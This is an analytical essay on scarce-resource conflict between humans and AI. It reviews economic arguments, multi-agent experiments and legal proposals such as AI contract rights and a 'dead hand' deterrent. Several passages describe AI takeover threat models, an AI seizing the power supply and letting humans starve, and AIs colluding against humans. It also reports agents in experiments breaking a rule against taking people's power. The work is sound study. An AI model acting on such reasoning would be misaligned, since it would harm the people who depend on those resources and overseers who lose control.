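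Shulman and Bostrom extend the argument to all digital minds, whose population could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. For example, if a thousand digital minds doubled their number every month, they would outnumber humanity in about two years, provided there was enough hardware and power. If companies kept making digital minds until the minds' wages only just covered their costs, people might be unable to live on such wages.

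Digital minds would also need less energy than people. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. This could harm people even if the shared goal is impersonal. Suppose that humans and an AI both want there to be as much good life as possible, and both count a month of digital life as equal to a month of human life. They would agree to give the energy to the digital minds, so there would be no conflict, but people would lose their energy supply because of the shared goal. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity.

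### Whether good values can compete

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between whether human labour can compete with AI and whether human values can remain competitive. He thinks that in the long run, biological humans will be unable to compete with AI at almost any kind of work. But highly competitive AI systems could gather resources and protect people on behalf of human values, just as a security guard can protect children whose parents are not good at fighting.

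Agents with good values could keep up with their rivals if they could copy any successful strategy those rivals used, an idea Carlsmith credits to Paul Christiano. A paperclip maximiser and an AI that wants people to flourish could expand in the same way and differ only in what they eventually did with their resources. Carlsmith mainly worries about what he calls "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An agent with such values might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would defeat their own purpose by copying that strategy.

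The same problem could arise on Earth at a much smaller scale. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its earnings on caring for people, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. After 50 years, the caring AI has about 29% of their combined wealth, and after a century it has about 14%. It is far richer than when it began, but if the two are bidding for a fixed amount of land, it can buy less and less. It could keep up with its rival by reinvesting everything for a century, but the people in its care need food during that time. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail human bodies among the handicaps that good values might have.

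Two AIs that want resources for some further purpose would both gain by agreeing not to waste them in a race. But an agent that enjoys the race has no reason to agree, so bargaining with it is of little use. Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would probably need limits on competition from agents with such values, although he fears that whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant or stop all progress.

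Carlsmith is unsure how much of an advantage these agents would have. One reader commenting on the transcript gave about an 80% chance that defending resources in space will be easier than seizing them. If so, slower agents could keep what they already had. Carlsmith also thinks that a world shaped by such competition might not be worthless, since the winners would have to be very intelligent and might be conscious.

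### Ownership, transfers and growth in supply

Hanson was fairly optimistic because cheap labour makes everything else more valuable. In his scenario, a person who had invested in land, companies and loans to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson later agreed that machines would greatly outnumber people and earn only enough to cover their costs, but that people could still live well above subsistence. The first row of the table above shows why ownership matters, since humans there benefit from the machines even though their wages are too low to live on.

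But many people own little apart from their ability to work, and those who own land may sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI agents to be more patient than people and to earn more from the same land, so they could outbid any human buyer. Each sale could make sense to the seller and still leave the next generation with nothing to live on, which is one argument for restricting such property rights.

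Governments could instead tax the gains and pay people an income. When AI systems earn $1,900 in the energy example, a tax of about 5% would raise $100. Transferring that to people would double their income to a tenth of the total, enough to buy the 10 units they need. Korinek and Stiglitz especially favour taxing land and other fixed resources, because nobody can respond to the tax by producing less land.

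The payments must keep up with prices, however. If the AI systems' income grew to $19,000 and people still received $100, they could buy only about one unit of energy. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest adjusting the income regularly for this reason. The tax in the example would have to rise to about 9.5%, but it would never need to exceed 10%, however rich the AI systems became, because people need only a tenth of the energy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds can claim transfers too, each new mind would add another claim, so no budget would be large enough. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their remedies depend on very capable AI agents continuing to respect the law.

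The remaining hope is that supply will grow fast enough for everyone. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* describes a projection that the world's electricity use will nearly double by 2050. Much more energy is available in principle, since humanity uses only a tiny fraction of what reaches Earth from the sun. In the example, doubling the supply to 200 units would give people the 10 units they need, even with 5% of total income. But if the AI systems' income also doubled, to $3,800, people would again get about 5 units.

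Supply therefore has to grow faster than the amount AI systems can spend on it. The IEA expects data centres to double their electricity consumption in about five years. If they kept doubling at that rate after 2030, they would use almost half as much electricity in 2050 as the whole world will in 2030. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently been falling at least tenfold each year. But the IEA says heavier uses, such as video generation and AI agents, are pushing demand up, since they can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

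## Experiments with AI agents that want the same scarce thing

AI systems already share chips, servers and electricity, and researchers have begun to test what AI agents do when their combined demand for a resource exceeds the supply. Researchers can give every agent exactly the same goal and then change the supply, the instructions or the model, which nobody can do with states or species. The experiments lack some realism because nearly all of the resources in them exist only in simulation.

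### Learning to attack a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. Each agent moves around a grid and earns one point for every apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns. Firing also takes time that an agent could have spent collecting apples, so it counts as conflict as well as competition.

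The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to fight.

Leibo and colleagues then matched agents that had learned to be peaceful against agents that had learned to be aggressive. In most of the settings that posed a dilemma, two peaceful agents did better than two aggressive ones, but each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, which gave each some time alone, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival got no time alone. The motive for aggression was greed when the rival was peaceful and fear when it was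 aggressive, and these are close to what Hobbes called gain and diffidence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which uses a newer version of the game, likewise notes that attacks waste time and reduce total welfare.

In Gathering, where an apple taken by one agent is lost to the other, agents with larger networks were more aggressive, apparently because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where both players can benefit from the same capture. Two wolves chase prey, and every wolf close to it at the moment of capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting together was the harder skill in this game.

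### Working for oneself or for the group

Researchers can describe a game's rules and goal to language models in words, so the models don't have to learn the game from nothing. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used such descriptions to change the agents' goals while keeping the resource the same. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units. Each agent gets what it requested unless the requests total more than 20, in which case the server multiplies every request by (20/total)².

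If all five agents request 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2. An agent that cares only about its own computing power does best by requesting 8 whatever the others do, so five such agents would each get half of what they would have got if they had all requested 4.

Moderate concern for the others would prevent this. Starting from an even split, an agent that raises its request slightly gains 0.6 units for each extra unit it asks for, while the other four together lose 1.6. If every unit of computing power is worth the same, an agent with a concern weight above 0.375 has no reason to ask for more than its share.

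Huang and colleagues gave every agent the goals of doing its own task well and keeping total requests within the server's capacity. Their prompts put the agent's own task first, put capacity first, or did not rank the two. The agents wasted the most computing power when their own task came first, but they overloaded the server under every prompt, even though they received a report on the losses after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back.

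Putting capacity first gave the agents only a partly shared goal. All five aimed to keep total requests at or below 20, but each still aimed to get as much of the 20 as it could, so they had to settle who would get less. An agent that strictly put capacity first could always have requested only 2 units. Either the models did not follow the ranking strictly, or they misjudged what the others would request. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

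In another of their tests, agents A, B and C queue in that order for a single GPU, a type of chip that runs AI models. Each has a ten-hour job in two stages and wants to finish it as cheaply as possible. Only 20 hours are available at the low price, enough for two of the three jobs. An agent that finishes a stage can move one of the others to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always for C, and C often moved A to the front in return. When the move cost nothing, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, which left B unable to finish. This happened less often when the move cost $80.

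All three agents had the same self-referring goal, and two of them allied against the third. In some trials, A noted that helping C made no difference to its own profit but would cause "instability for my competitors". An agent that cared only about its own profit would have had no preference, so this looks like mild spite, though A may also have hoped to benefit later from its rivals' trouble.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a small economy in which energy is scarce. Five agents, all small open models, start with a stock of energy and use some for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. Larger models use more per token. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and those that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

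The researchers told all the agents to survive. In half of the runs, they also told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the other half to maximise the total energy of all agents.

| Over 30 rounds | Maximise own energy | Maximise total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most generous agent's actions that were donations | 0% | 29% |
| Rounds that the largest model stayed active | 5.2 | 10.4 |
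| Times that several agents chose the same question | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| Agents that earned more energy than they spent | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Agents that worked for the group were more generous and interfered with each other less often, but they appear to have ended up with less total energy, which was their one shared goal. The smaller models kept reviving the two largest, which used far more energy than they gained, and sometimes ran out of energy as a result. Sharing an impersonal goal led the agents to give energy away, but it did not prevent them from misjudging how to reach that goal.

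Hansen and colleagues then made energy scarcer by halving the number of questions. On average, the two largest models shut down sooner. But the three smaller models still survived every run when they worked for themselves, and two of them earned more for each unit they used when they worked for the group. The researchers suggest that a shorter list of questions may have required less thinking. Agents working for themselves also chose the same question more often, 17.2 times per run instead of 12.8.

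In another version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one of the five models did so, four times in all, and only when it was working for itself. This is weak evidence that the models are peaceful, because an agent that wanted as much energy as possible for itself had nothing to gain from sabotage. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent got more apples by removing its rival.

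The agents in these tests also have their goals only because researchers wrote them into a prompt. A model instructed to hoard energy may not be pursuing it for its own sake, and would presumably stop if told to. Running out of energy has no consequences for it outside the simulation. The results show how models carry out competitive or cooperative instructions, but are much weaker evidence about an AI with terminal goals of its own.

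Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put AI agents in a simulated struggle to survive without telling them whether to compete or cooperate. In each run, four copies of one model drew power from a shared battery, and they could also take power that people needed, though a rule forbade it. Even when power was scarcest, all four could have survived by taking equal shares from the battery, but they almost never helped each other. Scarcity made nearly half of the 11 models tested behave worse and had no significant effect on the rest. Some models followed the rule however little power there was, while others broke it even when they had plenty. All the models had the same goal, so an agent's goal alone is not enough to predict how it will behave.

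### When everyone reasons alike

Agents can have the same goal without running on the same model or following the same strategy. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents in a financial market that all want to maximise their own profit. Some might be copies of one model, and others might come from rival companies. The copies might all buy the same share, or they might act differently because they have seen different information. These distinctions matter because agents that follow the same strategy can overload a resource even if none of them wants to harm the others.

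The economist W. Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994, using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2003) analyses a version in which 100 customers each decide whether to go to a bar with 60 seats, and nobody enjoys it when it is crowded. They cannot consult each other, so each has to guess how many others will come. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* points out that if everybody expects a crowd, the bar will be empty, while if everybody expects it to be empty, they may all turn up.

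Suppose all 100 customers follow the rule "go if the bar had free seats last time". They will all go one night and all stay at home the next. If each of them instead goes with probability 0.6, whatever the others do, attendance will average 60 and will typically be within about 5 of that. The bar will still be too full on nearly half of all nights, but only by a few people. In both cases the customers want the same thing and use the same method as each other, but their choices are perfectly correlated in the first case and independent in the second.

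In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models play a small version of this game. An agent gains a point if it goes when there is room or stays away when there isn't, and otherwise loses a point. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a coin would exceed it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may be better at finding patterns in past attendance, and so make the same choice at the same time.

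Tossing a coin is a demanding standard, however, because the scoring rewards agents for going more than half the time. If the other three agents toss coins, going is correct with probability 1/2 (when at most one of them goes), and staying away is correct with probability 1/8 (when all three go). If all four agents go with the same probability and none can do better by changing its own, that probability is about 0.65, and they exceed the capacity in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore overloaded the resource about as often as perfectly rational, selfish agents would, and only the larger models were clearly worse.

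Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size may not be the cause of that difference, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the researchers assigned to the agents. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents exceeded the capacity in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%, although all of them were trying to score as many points as possible. Some agents did very badly, including three that requested the resource in every round and never got it, and three others that held back so much that they went 100 rounds without it.

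Whether agents can avoid overloading a resource by using different models, which should make their choices less correlated, depends on how scarce the resource is, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson gave seven agents, built from six small language models, a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, an agent's model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource, and the agent's disposition determined how far it followed that prediction or did the opposite. When there was room for more than about half of the agents, diverse agents that adjusted their dispositions from experience almost never overloaded the resource. When there was less room, they often did. Johnson concludes that a city with 7 electric cars and 2 charging stations should run identical, cheap software in all the cars.

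That advice depends on a comparison with identical agents, whose results Johnson calculated instead of running the models. In effect, each of his best-performing identical agents flips its own coin, weighted to match the capacity. He also calculated results for identical agents that learn from experience. These did worst under scarcity, because all seven could end up making the same choice. The comparison supports the idea that correlated choices cause overload, but it does not establish whether seven real copies of one language model would do better than seven different models.

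Johnson also let the agents join groups with similar dispositions, and they usually formed two groups of three and left one agent alone. If each group moves together and independently of the others, the size of the swings in demand depends on the sum of the squares of the group sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 for seven agents moving together and 7 for seven acting independently. Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce and slightly increased it when there was plenty. But Johnson wrote the rules for joining and leaving groups into the program, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would form groups without such rules.

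When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet some agents won in 84% of rounds. An agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource, so these agents must usually have won without using it.

Language models may find it harder than people to act differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested models and people in coordination games, including some that reward players for making different choices. According to a summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), when the payoffs rewarded differences, people's choices diverged but the models' choices stayed as similar as before. The similarity that helps related models settle on the same option is a disadvantage when they need to choose different ones.

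### People and AI agents on the same roads

Few experiments make people and AI agents compete for the same resource. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) does so with a commuting game. Each day, travellers choose between two identical roads, and each wants to arrive quickly. The journey takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of travellers on that road. If they divide evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes. If nearly everyone picks the same road, the journey on that road takes almost 100 minutes.

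The researchers began with 50 copies of one model, GPT-5.4 mini. When they told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, the agents split almost evenly between the roads and took 64 minutes on average. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning about other drivers switching to that road. About 96% of the agents took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Most of the agents seem to have avoided the emptier road because they expected others to take it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, even after 100 rounds. The goal and the model were the same with and without the warning, so neither can explain the jam by itself.

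Not every model got stuck this way. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, it took 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But reasoning did not help GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. At its default setting, it crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. Unwarned agents that saw the previous day's travel times tended to choose the faster road too often. When about a quarter of them received the warning, their tendency to avoid that road roughly offset the others' tendency to take it.

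Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged 62 minutes without any such adjustment, close to the best possible result. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and they kept these habits throughout the game, which may be why the two roads stayed balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people with GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 and gave everyone the warning. They told the people that some of the other players were AI, but not how many. The groups with only people or only agents come from separate sessions.

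| AI agents among the 20 travellers | People's average journey (minutes) | AI agents' average journey (minutes) | Average for the whole group (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road and 5 people on the other, the formula gives journeys of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, so the people did almost as well as they could have. They did so without knowing accurately how many of the players were AI. When asked afterwards, they guessed between 63% and 69% on average, whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

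In this game, people and AI agents had the same self-referring goal, and the people did better because they used a different strategy. But if the agents had been choosing routes for human clients, those clients would have suffered the delays.

The advantage also depended on the agents repeating a mistake. They knew only their own last five journeys and did not learn to switch roads, while the people, who earned a bonus for shorter journeys, adapted within 40 rounds. AI agents that adapted faster than people could take the emptier road first. Nobody in the game could block a road or force another traveller off it, so the experiment tested how people and AI compete, not whether they would fight.

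## Goal designs and rules that reduce conflict

In the commuting game, a one-sentence warning was enough to jam a road, even though it didn't change what the travellers wanted. Designers and lawmakers can make much larger changes. They can choose an AI's goals and which laws cover it, and they have some influence over the supply of resources and what each side expects the other to do.

### Wanting someone else to have the coffee

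Stuart Russell wants robots to learn what people want without coming to want it for themselves. The Future of Life Institute describes his approach as a game in which a robot has no aim except to please its owner and starts out not knowing what she likes. By watching her morning routine, it learns that she values coffee, and it then makes her a cup before she asks.

A robot that copied a person's desire for coffee would compete with her for the last cup. Robots have no use for coffee, but she also charges her phone and locks her door, and a robot might well have a use for electricity and security.

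Russell's design changes the goal itself. An AI that wants nothing for its own use has no share to defend, so there is nothing to bargain over. It may even give way without being told to. The right to cross a four-way stop first is a small rival good, and Quanta Magazine reports that in related research, self-driving cars developed a habit of backing up slightly at these stops to signal that human drivers could go ahead.

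An AI may not end up pursuing the goal its developers meant to reward in training. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect apples in a world full of monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, so it seems to have learned to value them for their own sake. An AI rewarded for helping people will often have to acquire electricity, money and computing power first, and it could end up wanting those for their own sake too.

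Designers also have to decide whose welfare counts. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two groups in conflict each align an AI with their own interests, the AIs will be in conflict too. An AI designed to get Alice the last cup of coffee will compete with one designed to get it for Bob, even though neither AI has any use for coffee itself. AIs that gave equal weight to everyone's welfare would avoid this conflict, but people might not buy an AI that would sometimes favor others over them.

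Even if a developer got all this right, other people would have trouble confirming it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an essay about AI and law, gives the example of a utilitarian, someone who always does whatever produces the most good. If a utilitarian pushes you in front of a train, you can't easily tell whether it was for the greater good or out of malice. Societies have the same problem with companies and mostly deal with it through rules. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether its policy on breaks was the best possible one by an agreed set of values.

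### Shared law instead of shared values

Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether robots keep to a law both sides can accept than about whether they have the right values. He suggests that most people who had to leave their country would look for one where they could earn a living, buy what they liked cheaply and not worry much about theft, rather than compare answers to a values survey. Once robots are far more capable than people, he thinks, the choice is more like deciding where to retire, because people will have little to sell and will mainly need the robots to respect their savings.

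In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that people who love sea views are more likely to lose them to richer buyers if those buyers share their taste. He thinks large-scale peace depends mostly on ways to make commitments and monitor important actions, and that the parties need to understand each other only well enough to know what a deal requires.

The essay on superhuman values agrees with Hanson about self-referring goals, since it makes little difference to you whether a stranger enjoys the same pleasures as you do. But an AI that wanted *you* to enjoy them would be much better than a trading partner. The essay compares what people gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if its "most heartfelt wish" were to please them. It still expects law to matter more in practice, because people can check whether an AI keeps a rule. The exception is a single AI that quickly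 becomes more powerful than everyone else.

Barnett argues that an AI that can own property and earn wages can trade for what it wants and has no need to seize it. People could live on their investments and state benefits. Barnett also argues that other AIs would have reasons to protect these arrangements, because large-scale theft would disrupt the legal order they rely on to make plans. Newer models also make older AIs obsolete, so an AI that helped rob the weak would set a precedent its successors could use against it.

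Law and trade don't require humans and AI to share values, as with Barnett's paperclip maximiser. They help the two sides bargain by making promises easier to trust and peace more profitable, but the two sides still compete for the same scarce resources.

### How contracts might prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein turn the idea into a legal proposal. Under present law a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, so an AI with goals of its own has little to lose by rebelling. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

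| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court to hear the case and nobody left to bring it.

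Salib and Goldstein argue that a law that only protected AIs from deletion would not be reliable either. Whatever the AIs gained from it would come at humans' expense, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts can enforce a small contract, such as a vaccine in exchange for some computing time, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

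That calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the agents are very patient. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. That limit is about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% a year with one trade a week. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of small contracts, which would help, but peace would still depend on the agents' patience as well as on law.

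It also depends on trust, because an attack is still the best reply to an attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. Each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies all had something to sell, and none could easily have done without the others.

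### Why a superior AI would trade, and when it wouldn't

An AI might keep trading with people even after it surpasses them at every job. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in 30 minutes. She still hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. This is comparative advantage, and it depends on what the better worker would otherwise be doing. An AI could likewise pay people to look after its servers if its computing time were worth more in other work.

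Whether an AI would hire a person depends on which resource it is short of. Suppose a repair takes an AI one hour on a scarce chip and 1 unit of energy, while a person needs no chip but uses 5 units of energy in food and heating. An AI with spare energy but too few chips hires the person, while an AI short of energy does the repair itself and saves 4 units. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails in the second case, and that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

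Trade is therefore least reliable where human and AI needs overlap most. Copying human appetites into an AI would increase the overlap, because the AI would then be short of the same things as people. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors, and be short of chips instead. That might happen, but people would have to get through the energy shortage first.

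### When one side is strong enough to ignore the law

A much stronger party can ignore the law. But law works among people of similar strength because most of them will side with the victim, so a burglar who is stronger than any one householder still has to fear the rest of the town. Similarly, if there were many AIs and none could defeat all the others, humans might be safe even if they were weaker than each of the AIs. To rob humans, a group of AIs would have to win over most of the others without anyone reporting the plot, and each member would have to wonder whether it might be the next victim.

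This protection fails if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. It can also fail if most AIs agree on a limit to whom the law protects. The line between people and machines is an obvious limit to agree on, which Schelling would call a focal point. Hanson therefore advises people to live among robots, under the same institutions and with as few formal distinctions as possible.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is in some tension with that advice. They want to deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. These limits would slow the shifts in power that cause commitment problems and help humans judge how strong the AIs are, but they would also write the distinction between people and machines into law.

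Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference if an AI could win a war while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade: "We are dead either way." They argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point. However, rights could help it get there by letting it save money and buy computing power. They therefore propose attaching duties to the rights, with heavy fines for an AI that tries to gain power unlawfully, since fines can deter an AI that has property to lose.

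They also suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. People could live without such chips far more easily than the AI could. This might help because, in the bargaining model, humans with no chance of winning a war could get at most the fraction *d* that the war would destroy. A dead hand that raised *d* from 1% to 10% would raise their best possible share from 1% to 10%, provided the AI believed the threat and couldn't disable the system.

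Such shares may not be enough to live on. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, today's 8 billion people would fill about 4% of the world's land. A deal that gave them 1% would be better for both sides than war, but it would still be a catastrophe. Strict respect for property would not prevent a slower version of the same outcome, because people can lose resources to rising prices without anyone breaking the law.

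### Making the total much larger

Having far more to share can also make fighting less attractive. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, argues for this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. When total resources are fixed, one side can gain only if the other loses. If they grow by half, both sides can gain, but taking nearly everything still brings a large reward. If they grow a thousandfold, half is already so much that increasing a share to nine-tenths hardly seems worth a war.

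Drexler's argument uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two sides can split a total of *Q* units evenly or fight for all of it, with the loser keeping 1 unit. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a side that wins with probability *p* expects *p* × ln *Q* from fighting. The even split is worth ln(*Q*/2). The side prefers to fight only if

*p* > 1 − ln 2/ln *Q*

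With linear utility, where every unit is worth the same, it fights if *p* is greater than (*Q*/2 − 1)/(*Q* − 1).

| Total to divide | Chance of winning needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of winning needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 90% | just under 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | just under 50% |

Growth therefore deters an agent much more if its wants level off as it gets richer. It also works best between sides of similar strength. An AI that was 97% sure of winning would fight in every row of the table, even with logarithmic utility.

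The result also depends on the loser getting no share of the growth. If the loser kept a tenth of the total, the threshold with logarithmic utility would stay at 70% however large the total became, because moving from half to nine-tenths would be worth the same at any size. Drexler recognises the problem in a note. He thinks people judge such gains from their current position, and that his argument works only if they face something close to a single decision about a huge expansion. If growth came a few per cent at a time, each year's conflict would be over a nearly fixed total. An AI that wanted to expand quickly might also value human property most at the very beginning, when there was little else to build with.

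The first remedy, giving an AI an impersonal goal, can make abundance less effective at reducing conflict. "Save as many lives as possible" is impersonal, but it is also linear, since the millionth life counts as much as the first. If an AI with that goal disagreed with humans about how to use resources, having a thousand times more of them would make it hardly more cautious about fighting for control. Most human appetites fade as people satisfy them, so an AI with copied appetites might be easier to live with in this respect.

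Growth can't fully satisfy some human wants, though. Drexler lists relative status, where growth can help only to a degree, and power over others, which he calls problematic. For example, growth could not have let two people each be the sole ruler of Thebes. Drexler believes a poorer side can be secure against a richer one, but leaves the details for later work.

### Agents who expect to think alike

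Two agents with self-referring goals may also cooperate because they expect to make the same decision. Suppose they share a scarce resource, and each can either grab it or hold back. An agent that holds back loses 1 unit and gives the other 3.

| | The other holds back | The other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 each | you 0, the other 4 |
| **You grab** | you 4, the other 0 | 1 each |

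Each agent gets 1 more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should grab. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that two agents who reason identically will reach the same answer. They can therefore expect only 3 each if they hold back or 1 each if they grab, so both should hold back. He called this superrationality, and it doesn't require either agent to care about the other.

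The agents needn't be identical. Suppose that holding back should raise your estimate of the probability that the other agent holds back too, by an amount *b* between 0 and 1. Holding back then loses you 1 and gains you 3*b* on average, so you gain overall if *b* is above 1/3. An agent with a concern weight of *w* and no such expectation would hold back if 3*w* were greater than 1, which gives the same threshold. In this game, the fact that the agents reason similarly can fully replace concern for the other side.

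Many philosophers reject this reasoning because your choice does not cause the other agent's choice. According to causal decision theory, you should consider only the effects of your choice, so you should grab even against an exact copy of yourself. Under evidential decision theory, you should also consider what your choice reveals about the other agent.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) by letting each agent see a number that measures how different the two are. In their simplest example, each agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold. The number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9 to cheat a little. It now defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2, but it loses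 0.3 because the gap makes the other agent defect 10% of the time. Cheating therefore leaves the agent 0.1 worse off, this time because it causes the other agent to defect more often.

The number has to be accurate, however, and always defecting is also an equilibrium. When Oesterheld and colleagues started two learning agents from random settings, the agents generally ended up defecting. They partly cooperated after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

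Language models can respond to such a similarity score without special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a game of this kind. Without that information, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. Six of them defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom the welfare of both players, so they cooperated for selfish reasons.

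The other models' results show how fragile this approach is. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%, usually because it treated the other player's choice as fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% but never at 100%. Three models cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable, and some responded to scores that were just noise. An opponent could exploit such a model by inventing a score. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in games with more than two players.

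Reasoning alike helps two agents when both should do the same thing, such as holding back. It gives them no way to decide who gets the last megawatt, and it makes matters worse when they need to choose differently, as in the El Farol bar problem.

The similarity between people and AI may also be too weak to matter. In the example above, to justify sparing a power station, a town needs to believe that its restraint makes the AI's restraint at least a third more likely, but a town council's choice is poor evidence of what an AI will do. Copies of one model have much better grounds for that belief about each other. The mechanism could therefore settle disputes among AIs without settling those between AIs and people.
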